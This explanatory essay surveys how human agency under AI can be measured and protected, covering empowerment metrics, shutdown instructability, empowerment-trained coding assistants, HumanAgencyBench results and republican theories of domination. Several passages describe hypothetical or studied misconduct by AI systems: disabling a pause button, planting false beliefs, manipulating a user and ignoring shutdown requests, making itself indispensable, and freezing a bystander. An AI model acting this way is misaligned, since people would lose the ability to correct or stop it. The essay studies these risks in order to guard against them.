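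People also make mistakes, and more options mean more chances to pick the wrong one. In Heitzig and Potham's model, the best number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β describes how reliably the person picks the option that suits her goal. With ζ = 2, that is about 6 options when β is 2 and about 19 when β is 3. So the measure can justify giving the councillor a shortlist of clinic sites. But the formula assumes that every option serves a different goal, and three similar sites in the same district would add little to her power.

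Heitzig and Potham want AI systems to increase people's power without guessing what each person wants. They tested this in a small simulated world where a locked door separated a simulated person from her goal. In all five training runs, a robot that was given no information about her goal learned to fetch a key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

An AI system that serves many people also has to weigh one person's power against another's. Heitzig and Potham give each person a score of −2^(−W), where W is the person's power in bits, and add up the scores, so the first few options count most. Someone with no choice scores −1, someone with one bit scores −0.5, and even unlimited options cannot raise a score above 0. If two people have one bit each, their total is −1. Leaving one of them with no choice would bring the total below −1, however many options the other gained.

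This protection is weaker in larger groups. Suppose three residents have one bit each, for a total of −1.5. If the system takes away one resident's last choice and gives the other two 3 bits each, the total rises to −1 − 0.125 − 0.125 = −1.25, so the system would prefer the change. Multiplying W by 10 in the exponent would help, because more than 1,000 people would then have to gain before their gains outweighed one person's loss. But in a large enough population, any fixed multiplier can fail to protect someone.

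Maximising human power can reduce control in the narrow sense. Heitzig and Potham expect that their system would generally keep a pause button working but might disable a button that destroyed it, because a destroyed system can no longer help anyone. If it judged its help valuable enough, it might disable the pause button too. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if those beliefs helped them reach more goals. Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether such effects are undesirable, because the system would cause them only when doing so increased people's total power. But the system estimates that total itself, and people would need the pause button most when the estimate was wrong.

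Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect empowerment and goal-based power through a third quantity, "goal revelation", which is how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. If people can reliably reach their goals, the results reveal those goals, and results can reveal goals only if people's actions have an effect. The reverse does not hold. In one example, a working system and a system with its outcomes swapped both reveal 0.9 bits about a person's goal, but she reaches it 90 per cent of the time with the first and never with the second.

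The measures also disagree outside contrived cases. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 situations each, in which every outcome was a possible goal and nothing was swapped. Empowerment and goal revelation picked the same situation as best in 58 per cent of the environments, while goal revelation and a score based on reaching goals agreed in 42 per cent. Empowerment may therefore be a reasonable first indicator, but it is a poor target for an AI system to maximise.

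Towns could calculate something similar from records of how people use a system. Suppose that the system handles ten kinds of request, and that any action it takes satisfies two of them on average. A request picked at random would then succeed 20 per cent of the time. If residents get what they ask for 80 per cent of the time, their requests make a difference, and by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' formula the results carry at least 1.2 bits of information about what they wanted. A success rate of 20 per cent would be no better than chance. But the records would have to show what people were really trying to get. If the system had persuaded residents to want whatever was easiest for it to provide, as Mitelut and colleagues fear, their success rate would rise without any gain in influence.

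### Whether people could change their minds

One can test for such a hidden loss by asking what would happen if people wanted something else. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) makes this idea precise for the simplest instruction, to shut down. Its example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. The chatbot could talk her out of leaving, or open a new window after she asked it to stop.

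They set three conditions for what they call "shutdown instructability":

- The system is obedient if it shuts down whenever the person asks. In symbols, P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, where H = 0 is the request and S = 0 is the shutdown.
- It ensures vigilance if the person asks for a shutdown whenever, given what she knows, stopping would be better than continuing.
- It is cautious if shutting it down would not leave her worse off than a neutral baseline.

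The term "do" means we suppose the person makes the request, even if she normally wouldn't. A chatbot so charming that nobody ever asked to leave would have no record of disobedience, but it would fail this test if it ignored such a request when someone made one.

The third condition, caution, prevents a system from staying in power by making itself indispensable. The town's AI system might obey every instruction and report honestly, but run the grid so that switching it off would cause a blackout. A sensible council would then never switch it off, and without the caution condition the system could still pass the test.

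Carey and Everitt contrast these conditions with "shutdown alignment", which requires only that a system stop when stopping would be best for the person. One of their imagined chatbots manipulates the user and then does the opposite of what she says. It still stops at the right times because it has worked out what she really values. If she changed her mind and simply wanted the chatbot to obey her, it would obstruct her, even though its behavior until then would have looked fine.

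A system is non-obstructive if people would do at least as well with it as by shutting it down, even if their values and behaviour changed. A formal proof shows that a system meets this test for every change that leaves people vigilant if and only if it is obedient and ensures that they are vigilant. So a system that only predicts people's wishes well does not guarantee that they could choose differently.

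The conditions are hard to check in practice. To judge whether a person is vigilant, developers must know what would be good for her, and if they could program that into a system, they would have much less need for her instructions. The definition also permits some manipulation. Carey and Everitt describe a system that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant person would let it continue, because the benefits outweigh the harm. The theorem is therefore more useful for identifying what a system lacks than for certifying that people are in charge.

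### Assistants trained to empower people

Some researchers have used empowerment as a training goal as well as a measure. An assistant usually has to guess what a person wants, and it can be very unhelpful if it guesses wrong. An assistant trained to increase the person's empowerment can instead give them more options and let them choose. For instance, a robot might open several doors without knowing which one the person plans to use.

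Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) reported in *AvE* the first successful use of this idea with real people. Calculating empowerment exactly took too much computing power, so they used a substitute based on how varied the results would be if the person acted at random. Their assistant could not beat one that knew the person's goal, but it was useful when the goal was hard to infer.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) replaced the substitute with an estimate that improves with experience. The method records a person and an assistant acting together and learns to predict what will happen next. It rewards the assistant when knowing the person's action greatly improves the prediction, because this means the action made a difference. The method can work in larger simulated worlds than exact calculation allows, though these were still simple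 grids and video games.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models that help programmers. Coding assistants often suggest a long block of code that starts well but then relies on a wrong assumption, which the programmer has to find and fix. Ellis and colleagues wanted the assistant to write the obvious parts and stop when the programmer faced a real choice.

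The Empower method starts from finished programs, in this case written by another language model. It cuts each program at a random point and uses a language model to estimate how predictable the rest is. If the next four pieces of code have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, each given the pieces before it, the probability of the whole sequence falls from 0.9 to 0.72, then to 0.36 and 0.036. With a cut-off of 1/16, or about 0.06, the assistant would learn to write the first three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer.

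Ellis and colleagues compared this assistant with an untrained version of the same model whose suggestions they capped at 20 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. Eighteen people used each assistant for 15 minutes on a Python problem, without knowing which was which:

| | Empower | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred for future use | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | About 208 | About 333 |
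| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Programmers accepted a larger share of Empower's suggestions but fewer in total, about 17 each compared with about 21 from the untrained assistant, because Empower made far fewer. They seem to have liked an assistant that interrupted them less and left more of the work to them. This is a good sign for agency, but a rule limiting how often the untrained assistant made suggestions might have pleased them just as much. The study did not test whether the finished programs reflected the programmers' own decisions more closely.

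In a larger test, another language model played the programmer on 554 competition problems. Training the assistant with Empower raised the simulated programmer's success rate by an average of 192 per cent over a more conventional training method. This shows that the assistant was useful, but the test could not show whether it protected agency, because a simulated programmer has none.

The method also treats predictable choices as safe to give up. That is reasonable for routine code, but people can be most predictable about what matters most to them. Everyone in town might know that a councillor will vote to keep the children's ward open. An assistant that cast the vote for her would save her some time, but she would no longer make the decision, and the assistant might keep voting that way after she had a reason to change her mind.

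### Helping one person at another's expense

An assistant can make its user more powerful by taking options away from other people. If one resident's assistant books every early appointment at the clinic in case the resident wants one, the neighbours have fewer appointments to choose from, even though the assistant isn't trying to harm them.

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), first circulated as *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues tested how often an assistant that helps one person disempowers another. They simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant on a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. One version of the assistant learned to maximise the user's effective empowerment, and another learned to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither took the bystander's interests into account. The researchers then compared the bystander's effective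 empowerment with its level when the assistant acted at random.

They created 100 layouts for each of four sets of abilities. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment:

| What the assistant could do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
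| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Greater ability did not always make things worse for the bystander, because an assistant that could move any box had more ways to help the user without blocking anyone else. The training goal mattered most when the assistant could also freeze the bystander for three turns. The assistant that inferred goals probably froze the bystander to stop it from getting in the user's way. The other assistant had less reason to do so, because it calculated the user's empowerment assuming that the bystander would move at random.

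Some bystanders were worse off because the assistant did nothing. In one layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box. The user never needed to go there, so the assistant learned to leave the box where it was. An assistant acting at random would sometimes have moved it.

The simulation is much simpler than a real town, and its bystanders could not complain, adapt or get their own assistant. The percentages therefore can't predict how often real assistants will harm other people. They do show that good intentions towards the user are not enough to protect others, because the assistants harmed bystanders without aiming to.

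In a further test, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Across 106 layouts in which the original empowerment-trained assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result. Someone therefore has to decide how much each person's influence should count, the same problem Heitzig and Potham face with their scores. This decision gets harder when an assistant affects thousands of bystanders and has little information about what any of them can do.

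### Testing how assistants behave

Calculating empowerment exactly requires a complete model of what people can do and what would follow, which nobody has for everyday conversations. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested whether AI assistants behave in six ways that should support agency. A language model wrote 500 messages from imaginary users for each behaviour. Another model, OpenAI's o3, graded each reply by starting from 10 points and subtracting some for specific faults. For example, an assistant lost 7 points if it gave the answer to a student who had asked only for guidance.

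The average scores of 25 models were low to moderate:

| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for help but leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, ahead of benefits such as money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Writes a detailed paragraph with one false statement | 39.6% |
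| Defer important decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for help in working something out | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |

No developer did best on everything. Anthropic's models had the highest overall score but the lowest score for avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1 per cent. Newer models did better on some measures and worse on others. Four of the latest models scored between 62 and 81 per cent for asking clarifying questions, while 12 older ones scored below 10 per cent. But Anthropic's scores for maintaining social boundaries fell from about 90 per cent with its Claude 3.5 models to between 12 and 24 per cent with Claude 4. Developers can evidently train assistants to behave in these ways, but more capable assistants do not always do so.

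Some of the six behaviours are open to dispute. Someone who has thought about a job offer for weeks may deliberately ask an assistant for a verdict to settle the matter. An assistant that refused would score well but might not serve her agency. Clarifying questions can also waste the time of an experienced user who left out details on purpose. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge such conflicts and advise developers not to treat the scores as a target.

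People also disagree about the right grades. Sturgeon and colleagues asked 468 people to assess 900 of the replies. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the AI grader, o3, scored 0.58 against the average human score. A typical person scored 0.32 against the average of the other people's scores. The AI grader is at least as consistent with general opinion as one paid rater, but general opinion may be a weak standard for such a contested idea.

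A larger limitation is that the benchmark tests single replies to invented messages. Sharma and colleagues' study of real conversations found users who repeatedly came back to ask what message to send next, a pattern that testing single replies would miss. The benchmark also measures what assistants do, not how much influence people have afterwards. A student might ignore even perfect guiding questions and get the answer elsewhere.

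The published results first covered 20 models and now cover 25, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. No results appear to have been published for models released in 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to the assistants people use now. Some scores changed so much from one generation to the next that even the direction of change since then is uncertain.

### Influence now and the chance of losing it for good

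These measures mostly describe people's influence at one time or over a short period. In Yang and colleagues' simulation, for example, empowerment covered only the next three steps. Such measures can miss whether a town will soon regain influence it has lost or permanently lose the influence it still has.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, published in October 2026, uses two separate measures. H is the amount of effective agency people have at a given moment, from 0 for none to 1 for strong influence. Q is the probability that people will avoid a permanent loss of agency, given that a particular hazardous process is under way, so the chance of permanent loss is 1 − Q. A temporary loss followed by recovery counts as avoiding permanent loss.

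Suppose one town lets an AI system make every decision about its grid, clinics and budget for three months after a flood. H might be only 0.2 during the emergency. But the town has kept its engineers, second supplier and manual switches, so Q might be 0.98, which means a 2 per cent chance of permanent loss. In another town, the council still debates and changes the system's plans every week, so H might be 0.8. But the town's last engineers are about to retire, and it is about to sign a contract that makes the system almost impossible to replace. Q might therefore be 0.6, which means a 40 per cent chance of permanent loss.

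These numbers are invented, and there is no agreed way to measure H or Q. H is easier to study, because researchers can observe how people's decisions affect results, or change an instruction and see what happens. Estimating Q means forecasting what people could still do after things had gone wrong. Q also depends on the hazard, since a town that is well prepared for a faulty system may be unprepared for a supplier that refuses to let it leave.

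Neither number alone proves that a loss is irreversible. A low H may be temporary, and a low Q is an estimate of what might happen. To prove that the second town had lost its agency for good, one would have to show that it could not train new engineers, break the contract or get help from a neighbouring town.

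## Whether people are free under an AI that could overrule them

Suppose a town council spends a month deciding what to do about traffic in the market square. It can close the square to cars, charge drivers to enter, or leave things as they are. Residents complain about the noise, shopkeepers worry about losing customers, and the council votes to close the square. The town's AI system publishes the bylaw and changes the traffic lights. Nobody knows that the system would have stopped the council from leaving things as they were. It never needed to intervene, because the council chose to close the square.

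The council seems to have made its own decision, but an AI could have overruled it. Philosophers have studied both parts of this situation, mostly without AI in mind, and their conclusions seem to conflict.

### Responsibility without alternatives

*Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (Frankfurt, 1969) argued against the widely accepted principle that someone is morally responsible for an action only if she could have done otherwise. Frankfurt began with a man called Jones, who has already decided to do something when someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. One version of Jones is so stubborn that the threat has no effect on him. Another panics, forgets his decision and acts from fear alone. A third would have given in to the threat, but acts only on the reasons he already had. Frankfurt held the third Jones fully responsible, although the threat would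 have made him do the same thing anyway.

A critic could answer that this Jones was still able to defy the threat and accept the penalty. Frankfurt therefore replaced the threat with a man called Black, who watches Jones make up his mind. If Jones is about to choose something Black dislikes, Black will hypnotise him or manipulate his brain to make him choose what Black wants. Black can tell in time because, for example, Jones's face always twitches before he makes such a choice. But Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Jones had no alternative, but Frankfurt concluded that he is exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black.

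Frankfurt's reason was that Black plays no part in explaining what Jones did. Without Black, Jones would have done the same thing in the same way. Frankfurt proposed that people lose responsibility for an action when they do it only because they could not have done otherwise.

The council's case is similar. Without the AI system's readiness to intervene, the same councillors would hear the same complaints and pass the same bylaw. If the shops then fail, residents can fairly blame the council. Frankfurt noted that his example would work equally well with a machine programmed to do what Black does, or with natural forces that have no design behind them.

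This defence of the council works only if the system had no influence. If the councillors knew that it could block them and dropped one option from the agenda to avoid trouble, the decision would be only partly theirs, because without the system they would have discussed that option and might have decided differently.

People can be responsible for a decision without having agency, which also requires real options and the ability to make a difference. The council had two real options left, because it could have charged drivers instead of closing the square. If the system had been ready to block the charge as well, the council would still have acted for its own reasons, but the square would have closed whatever it decided.

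Frankfurt's argument remains disputed. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* describes the "flicker of freedom" objection, which is that Jones still had a small alternative because he could at least have produced the sign that makes Black step in. Such an alternative could be valuable to the council, because starting to vote the other way would force the system to reveal its power. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* rejects Frankfurt's strategy and argues that his stories should not change the mind of anyone who starts from the commonsense principle. But even a critic can accept that the unused block does not explain why the council closed the square.

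### The kindly master

Philip Pettit's work on freedom leads to a much less comforting conclusion. Pettit told Persuasion that being free in ancient Rome basically meant not having a boss. Philosophers call the modern version of this idea republicanism, which is unrelated to the American political party.

In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that an agent dominates someone in a choice if it has the power to interfere more or less at will, even if it never does. An agent interferes by removing an option, replacing it with a different one (typically by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. For example, an employer that could fire staff for their political opinions dominates them even if it lets them speak freely at election time, because they can do so only while the employer allows it.

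The standard illustration is a slave whose master is kind and leaves him alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* explains that if freedom were just the absence of interference, this slave would be fairly free. He would become freer as he learned to read his master's moods and stay on his good side. Republicans find this absurd. This skill improves his life, but he needs it only because he has a master.

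By this account, the council is unfree if the system can block bylaws at will, even if it has never blocked one and the councillors never knew it could. The problem also extends beyond traffic. The scientist Joseph Priestley argued in 1769 that if England had the power to make the American colonists pay one penny, it could use the same power to take their last penny. Similarly, if the system could block a budget as easily as a traffic rule, the council could pass any bylaw only with the system's permission.

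Pettit considers domination clearly objectionable when it threatens people's basic liberties, such as speaking, associating with others, moving house and managing their own affairs, but does not count every small power over others as a serious wrong. Under what Pettit calls the eyeball test, people are adequately protected if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Pettit also accepts that dominating a group matters because of how it affects individuals. The council's position therefore matters because residents govern themselves through it.

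### Authorship and status

The two verdicts are compatible because Frankfurt's argument is about whose reasons produced a decision, while Pettit's is about where people stand in relation to those with power over them. For example, a slave may write a poem that is entirely his own work while remaining under his master's power.

A town can have either without the other:

| Situation | Are the decisions the council's own? | Is the council free from domination by the system? |
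|---|---|---|
| The system could block any bylaw, but the council does not know and the system never acts | Yes | No |
| The council knows this and avoids proposals that the system might block | Partly | No |
| The council approves everything the system proposes, but could easily replace it | Hardly | Yes |
| The council debates its own proposals and could easily replace the system | Yes | Yes |

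Republican freedom therefore does not guarantee agency, since the rubber-stamping council has no master but makes no use of its independence. Authorship does not answer a complaint about status either. The council in the first row can still reasonably object to its status, even though it thought carefully about traffic.

### Sparrow's argument about friendly AI

In 2023 the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied Pettit's account to superintelligence in "Friendly AI will still be our master". The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had remarked decades earlier that, if people were lucky, intelligent machines might keep them as pets. Sparrow argued that pets with kind owners are still pets. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out the argument in numbered steps, which come to this:

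1. People should want to be free.
2. If they should want to be free, they should not want anything to dominate them.
3. Anything that can interfere arbitrarily in their choices dominates them.
4. A friendly superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily in their choices.
5. So people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Few people would deny the first premise outright, and Pettit also thinks that justice and democracy depend on freedom. The second and third follow from his definitions. The fourth needs the most defence, and it depends largely on what "arbitrarily" means. In this debate, interference is arbitrary when the people who suffer it have no control over it, even if it is neither random nor cruel.

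Sparrow considered several reasons to think that a friendly AI's power would not be arbitrary. One is that it might interfere only for people's own good, but a benevolent dictator might do the same. Another is that it might ask people what they want and take their answers into account. Sparrow replied that citizens need more than this from a government, because their final protection is the ability to overthrow it, and nobody could overthrow a superintelligence.

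The fourth premise is therefore nearly true by assumption for a system that could defeat any human attempt to restrain it. For a weaker system, like the town's, whether the premise holds depends on facts such as who can work the switches.

Sparrow's conclusion is harder to accept than the premises, because it treats the loss of freedom as decisive. Most people value other things too, and might give up some freedom to end most diseases. Anyone who sees the state mainly as a service provider, as the writer Scott Alexander does, may not mind the loss much. Sparrow's argument shows that people would suffer a serious loss even under a friendly AI, but not that this loss would outweigh every benefit.

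Luck argues that a perfectly good God would also have power that nobody could check, so the same premises imply that people should not want God to exist. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to reject a premise, and Luck rejects the strong form of the first. In Luck's view, people should want to be "optimally" free, meaning as free as they can be while something can still stop them for the right reasons. Luck imagines that people grow decadent with the help of a superintelligence and decide to destroy alien civilisations before these become a threat. In that case, a system able to stop them would be better than one that could never act against their interests. Luck adds that parents dominate their children and that, within limits, they should.

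Someone who gives this reply accepts that people under such a system would be less free, and disputes only whether that would be bad. The reply also depends on the system being right. In the story we know that it is, but the people it stops would disagree with it, and they might not be able to tell a wise intervention from a mistaken one. Luck is not particularly confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent. The comparison with parents also supports limits on power, since children grow up and the law restrains parents in the meantime. The *Republicanism* entry argues that children's rights improved family life precisely because they reduced parents' arbitrary power.

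### Whether good design is enough

Designers might build a system that must always act in people's interests. Pettit once described power as arbitrary when nothing forces it to track the interests of the people it affects, and such a system might not dominate anyone under that description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) explains that Pettit now prefers to speak of uncontrolled power.

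Pettit illustrates the difference with an example. Andrea gives Bob the key to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only at 24 hours' notice, however much she begs. When he refuses her at midnight, he frustrates her wishes but does not dominate her, because she set the rule and can end it with a day's notice. If Bob instead took the key without asking, because he knows that drinking is bad for her, he might serve her interests equally well, but he would have taken control of the cupboard from her. An AI system that blocks bylaws under a rule the council wrote and can repeal is like Bob in the first case, while one that blocks them because its designers correctly worked out what is good for the town is like Bob in the second.

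It is also not enough for the system to hold back because it values human freedom. A master's good character does not check his power, because it is part of the same will that the slave depends on. Republicans want to reduce a prince's power rather than make him more virtuous, which was the aim of the books of advice once written for princes.

Critics reply that by this standard too many people count as dominating others. A gentle giant could injure his neighbours, and a devoted nurse could harm her patients, but it seems wrong to say that they dominate anyone. Republican theorists usually answer that these people are subject to checks. The police, the courts and the neighbours would deter violence even if the giant were not gentle. That answer would not apply to an AI system that had a good character but no such checks.

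Pettit does allow one kind of internal limit, which must disable the agent as a deep neurosis might. So if designers could build an AI system that could not even form a plan to block a bylaw, it arguably would not have the power to block one. Sparrow doubted that something with such fixed limits on its desires would count as an agent. Luck has a good answer to this doubt. Most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and they are still agents.

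A more serious difficulty is that someone has to keep the limit in place. If retraining could remove it, the town's safety depends on whoever controls the training. A supplier that could change the system's values overnight could use the system to interfere in the town's affairs, so the residents would be under the supplier's power instead of the system's.

### Whether only the probability matters

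The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer argue that power reduces people's freedom to the extent that it makes constraints likely, so unused power does not make people unfree by itself. They defend a version of negative liberty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) defines as the absence of obstacles, barriers or constraints. In *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"*, Carter and Shnayderman contrast this liberal view with the republican view that the mere possibility of constraint is enough to make people unfree.

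Carter and Kramer can still explain why slaves with kind masters are usually unfree. A slave may be able to go to market if he bows to his master first, but not if he refuses, so the master's power prevents some combinations of actions. Goldwater reports that they concede that, on their view, the slave's unfreedom depends on likelihood and is therefore contingent.

Two imaginary towns that each pass 50 bylaws a year show how the views differ. In one, an AI system that nobody can overrule has a 1 in 1,000 chance of blocking each bylaw, so it blocks one about every 20 years. In the other, a court that residents can reform strikes down 1 bylaw in 50, or about one a year. If everything else is equal, the town with the AI system is freer on the probability view, while the town with the court is freer on Pettit's.

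Pettit answers that power gives people two separate reasons for concern. They should worry more about interference the more likely it is, but they can also object to someone having power over them now, however unlikely that person is to interfere.

The probability view captures a difference that Pettit's definition misses: the same power can threaten some people more than others. The political scientist Ian Shapiro imagines a playground bully who could beat up any smaller child but is known to attack only black children. The bully has the same physical power over the white children, but they have much less to fear. Similarly, if the town's system could block any bylaw but would only ever block those that help the northern district, northern residents would have a stronger complaint than everyone else.

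For AI, though, the probability is very hard to know. A figure such as 1 in 1,000 would come from the system's past behaviour, perhaps in years when it had no reason to block anything, and an update could make the figure worthless. The town's engineers can much more easily find out whether they can override the system, because they can try. So even people who care only about probability have good reason to want checks. In *Being Free, Feeling Free*, Laborde (2024) gives probability a place within republicanism, arguing that in specific circumstances people's freedom can depend on the risk they are warranted in believing they face. Residents dealing with an opaque system might be warranted in believing the risk is considerable.

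The views still conflict over a system that has unlimited power and is certain never to use it. Pettit seems right that people under such a system lack the standing of people who govern themselves, but Carter and Kramer also seem right that living under it gives people less to fear than living under an unreliable one.

### Could the neighbours do the same?

Niko Kolodny objects that Pettit's account makes domination inescapable. If enough residents of a town joined forces, they could drive out any neighbour. If that ability counts as domination, everyone is already dominated by thousands of possible groups, and the AI system only adds one more dominator.

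Pettit replies that a gang that might form is different from an agent that already exists. People have reason to fear the possible gang in proportion to how likely it is to form, but it has no power over anyone yet. A crowd starts to dominate someone when its members know that they would back one another. In Pettit's example, the hostile racists who fill a café dominate a newcomer if each of them knows that the others would support an insult. The *Domination* entry contrasts a professor, whom students could in theory chase off campus, with a homeless person who enters an expensive restaurant. The diners and staff have reason to expect that others would join in, but the students don't.

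Kolodny, building on work by Thomas Simpson, also objects that if citizens together are strong enough to control the state, they must be strong enough to dominate any individual. Pettit answers that citizens can act together only where they have a shared plan, such as an election. Drivers, for example, jointly avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but those rules give them no way to organise an attack on cyclists.

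Pettit's reply works for ordinary crowds, and it suggests that a powerful AI system is a greater threat to people's freedom than a crowd is. Residents who wanted to persecute someone would have to find one another, agree on a plan and trust that others would carry it out. A single system that runs the grid and the clinics could act without any of this coordination. Separate AI agents may also combine easily, as the roughly 700 that joined the attack on Hugging Face did.

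The reply does make people's freedom rather fragile, because a few messages could turn a harmless crowd into a dominating one. AI tools that help people organise could therefore protect people from the state but also increase domination by neighbours.

### Whether a dominator needs a will

Frankfurt's argument gives the same result whether a person, a machine or a force of nature is standing by to intervene. Pettit's result depends on which it is, because only an agent that can interfere at will can dominate. A flood, for example, could wreck the market square without dominating the town.

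Under Pettit's test, a system is an agent if it reliably achieves a goal as circumstances vary, guided by how it represents them. Some agents follow ready-made plans for a few situations, like lifeguards with a drill for each emergency, while others make new plans as they go. Pettit applies the test to people and groups, but it doesn't mention feelings or consciousness. The town's system makes plans and adjusts them to events, so it seems to qualify as an agent.

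Pettit adds that agents dominate others only if they are aware of their means of interfering. If the town's system had no representation of its ability to block bylaws, it would not dominate the council until it formed one.

A simple program that rejects any budget above a fixed limit has no will in this sense. But someone who can change the limit, such as a supplier, may still dominate the town through it. The *Domination* entry discusses warehouse workers who cannot contest the decisions of the software that sets their workload and cuts their hours. On the usual republican view, the company dominates them and the software is its tool. Other philosophers, including Dorothea Gädeke and Rafeeq Hasan, think social structures can themselves dominate people. Their view would be useful if nobody, including the company, could change what the software did.

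Kolodny's theory handles the case of an AI system that escapes its owners' control less well than Pettit's does. Kolodny thinks that the basic complaint is against being another person's inferior, and that only natural persons can stand in this relation. It seems to follow that an AI system could not wrong people in this way, although its owners could. If the system escaped their control, the complaint would disappear, even though the council would be as powerless as before.

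### What would keep an AI system from dominating

Pettit's account allows powerful AI systems, as it allows powerful governments, but the system's power would have to be contestable, revocable and subject to outside checks.

Power is contestable if people can challenge its use and get a fair hearing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, republicans hold that officials must give reasons the public can debate, everyone must have an equal opportunity to object, and impartial bodies must hear the objections. If the town's system refused someone a clinic appointment, it would have to explain why, and a body it did not run would have to hear the appeal.

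An external check is a limit that someone other than the system enforces. The political theorist Frank Lovett has argued that well-known and reliably enforced rules are enough to prevent domination, even if the people under them had no part in making them. But Lovett was once willing to accept that apartheid might stop being domination if officials strictly followed its rules, which suggests that people must also be able to change the rules. Pettit identifies three powers that citizens need to deny the state, and the system could hold a version of each over the town. It could make it hard for the town to leave by storing its records in a form that no competitor could read, single out one family for worse treatment, or decide by itself what counts as a fair waiting list.

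Power is revocable if the council can take it back in practice. How to design power that can be revoked is a separate problem.

If the council really can replace the system, that ability can keep the council free even when unused, just as the system's unused ability to block bylaws can make the council unfree.

Even then, the system would sometimes disappoint people. Pettit's "tough-luck test" for governments could apply here too. If the system puts an electricity substation beside someone's house, she should have good reason to think that she was unlucky and that the decision did not depend on hostility or indifference towards her. She might be wrong to suspect ill will, but she would need more than the system's assurance to find out.

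All this is achievable, at least in principle, while people and institutions can restrain the system. Non-domination comes in degrees, so partial checks are worth having. But a superintelligence that could defeat every check would meet the conditions only for as long as it chose to. Even if the council had an off switch that had worked in every test, the switch would work only while the system allowed it to.

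## What people can still do for themselves when AI settles the large questions

A superintelligence that nobody can overrule might leave most of daily life alone. In the town, the AI system would decide how to generate power, which industries to attract and how to deal with the neighbours. Residents would still choose whom to marry, what to grow in their gardens and how to run the choir. People would give up control over the direction of civilisation but keep "local agency" over their own lives, relationships, communities and chosen projects. Local agency would be worth little if the system's help made their choices pointless, so anyone who finds the idea attractive needs to explain what would prevent that.

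### Rules instead of a guardian

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described the danger in *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), an essay about the Culture, a rich and peaceful society in the novels of Iain M. Banks. Superintelligent machines called Minds run its ships and cities. People who want something ask a Mind for it, so they have little reason to grow stronger or wiser. They help less advanced civilisations, but the Minds could do that work better and faster. Yudkowsky compared the Culture's people to the children in C. S. Lewis's Narnia, who are supposed to help the lion Aslan defeat the White Witch, although Aslan hardly needs them.

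Yudkowsky thought that token roles like these could not give life meaning. In his view, people need a future to make for themselves, with the Minds off their "playing field" while they make it. He did not want to rule out greater minds forever, since people could gradually grow into such minds themselves and then decide who else should exist. One reader objected that whoever grew fastest would leave everyone else overshadowed again. Yudkowsky's scheme seems to need a limit on how far ahead one person can get, and someone strong enough to enforce it.

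Yudkowsky's *Free to Optimize* (2009) proposes a way for a superintelligence to help without taking over. It starts from the legal principle that courts follow earlier decisions, even when a judge today might make a better one. Predictable courts let people sign contracts and make plans. A superintelligence could likewise give the world better rules, keep them stable and simple enough to understand, and otherwise stay out of people's lives. People could then learn the rules and plan around them instead of asking for exceptions, just as engineers design aeroplanes to account for gravity.

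Help can weaken people because they expect a rescue and stop trying, as some heirs to large trust funds do. It can also break the link between their choices and the results, even if they try as hard as ever. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that wants someone to have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that she will earn $999,750, so it gives her $250 and leaves. She seems to have made nearly all of the money herself. But if she had been going to earn nothing, the AI would have predicted that too and given her the whole million. Two fixed gifts show the difference:

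| What she would earn herself | AI tops her up to $1,000,000 | AI gives her $250 regardless | AI gives her $1,000,000 regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1,000,000 | $250 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $500,250 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

The top-up in the last row is tiny, but it means her work doesn't affect how much she ends up with. The fixed gift of a million is 4,000 times as large, yet every dollar she earns still adds a dollar to her total.

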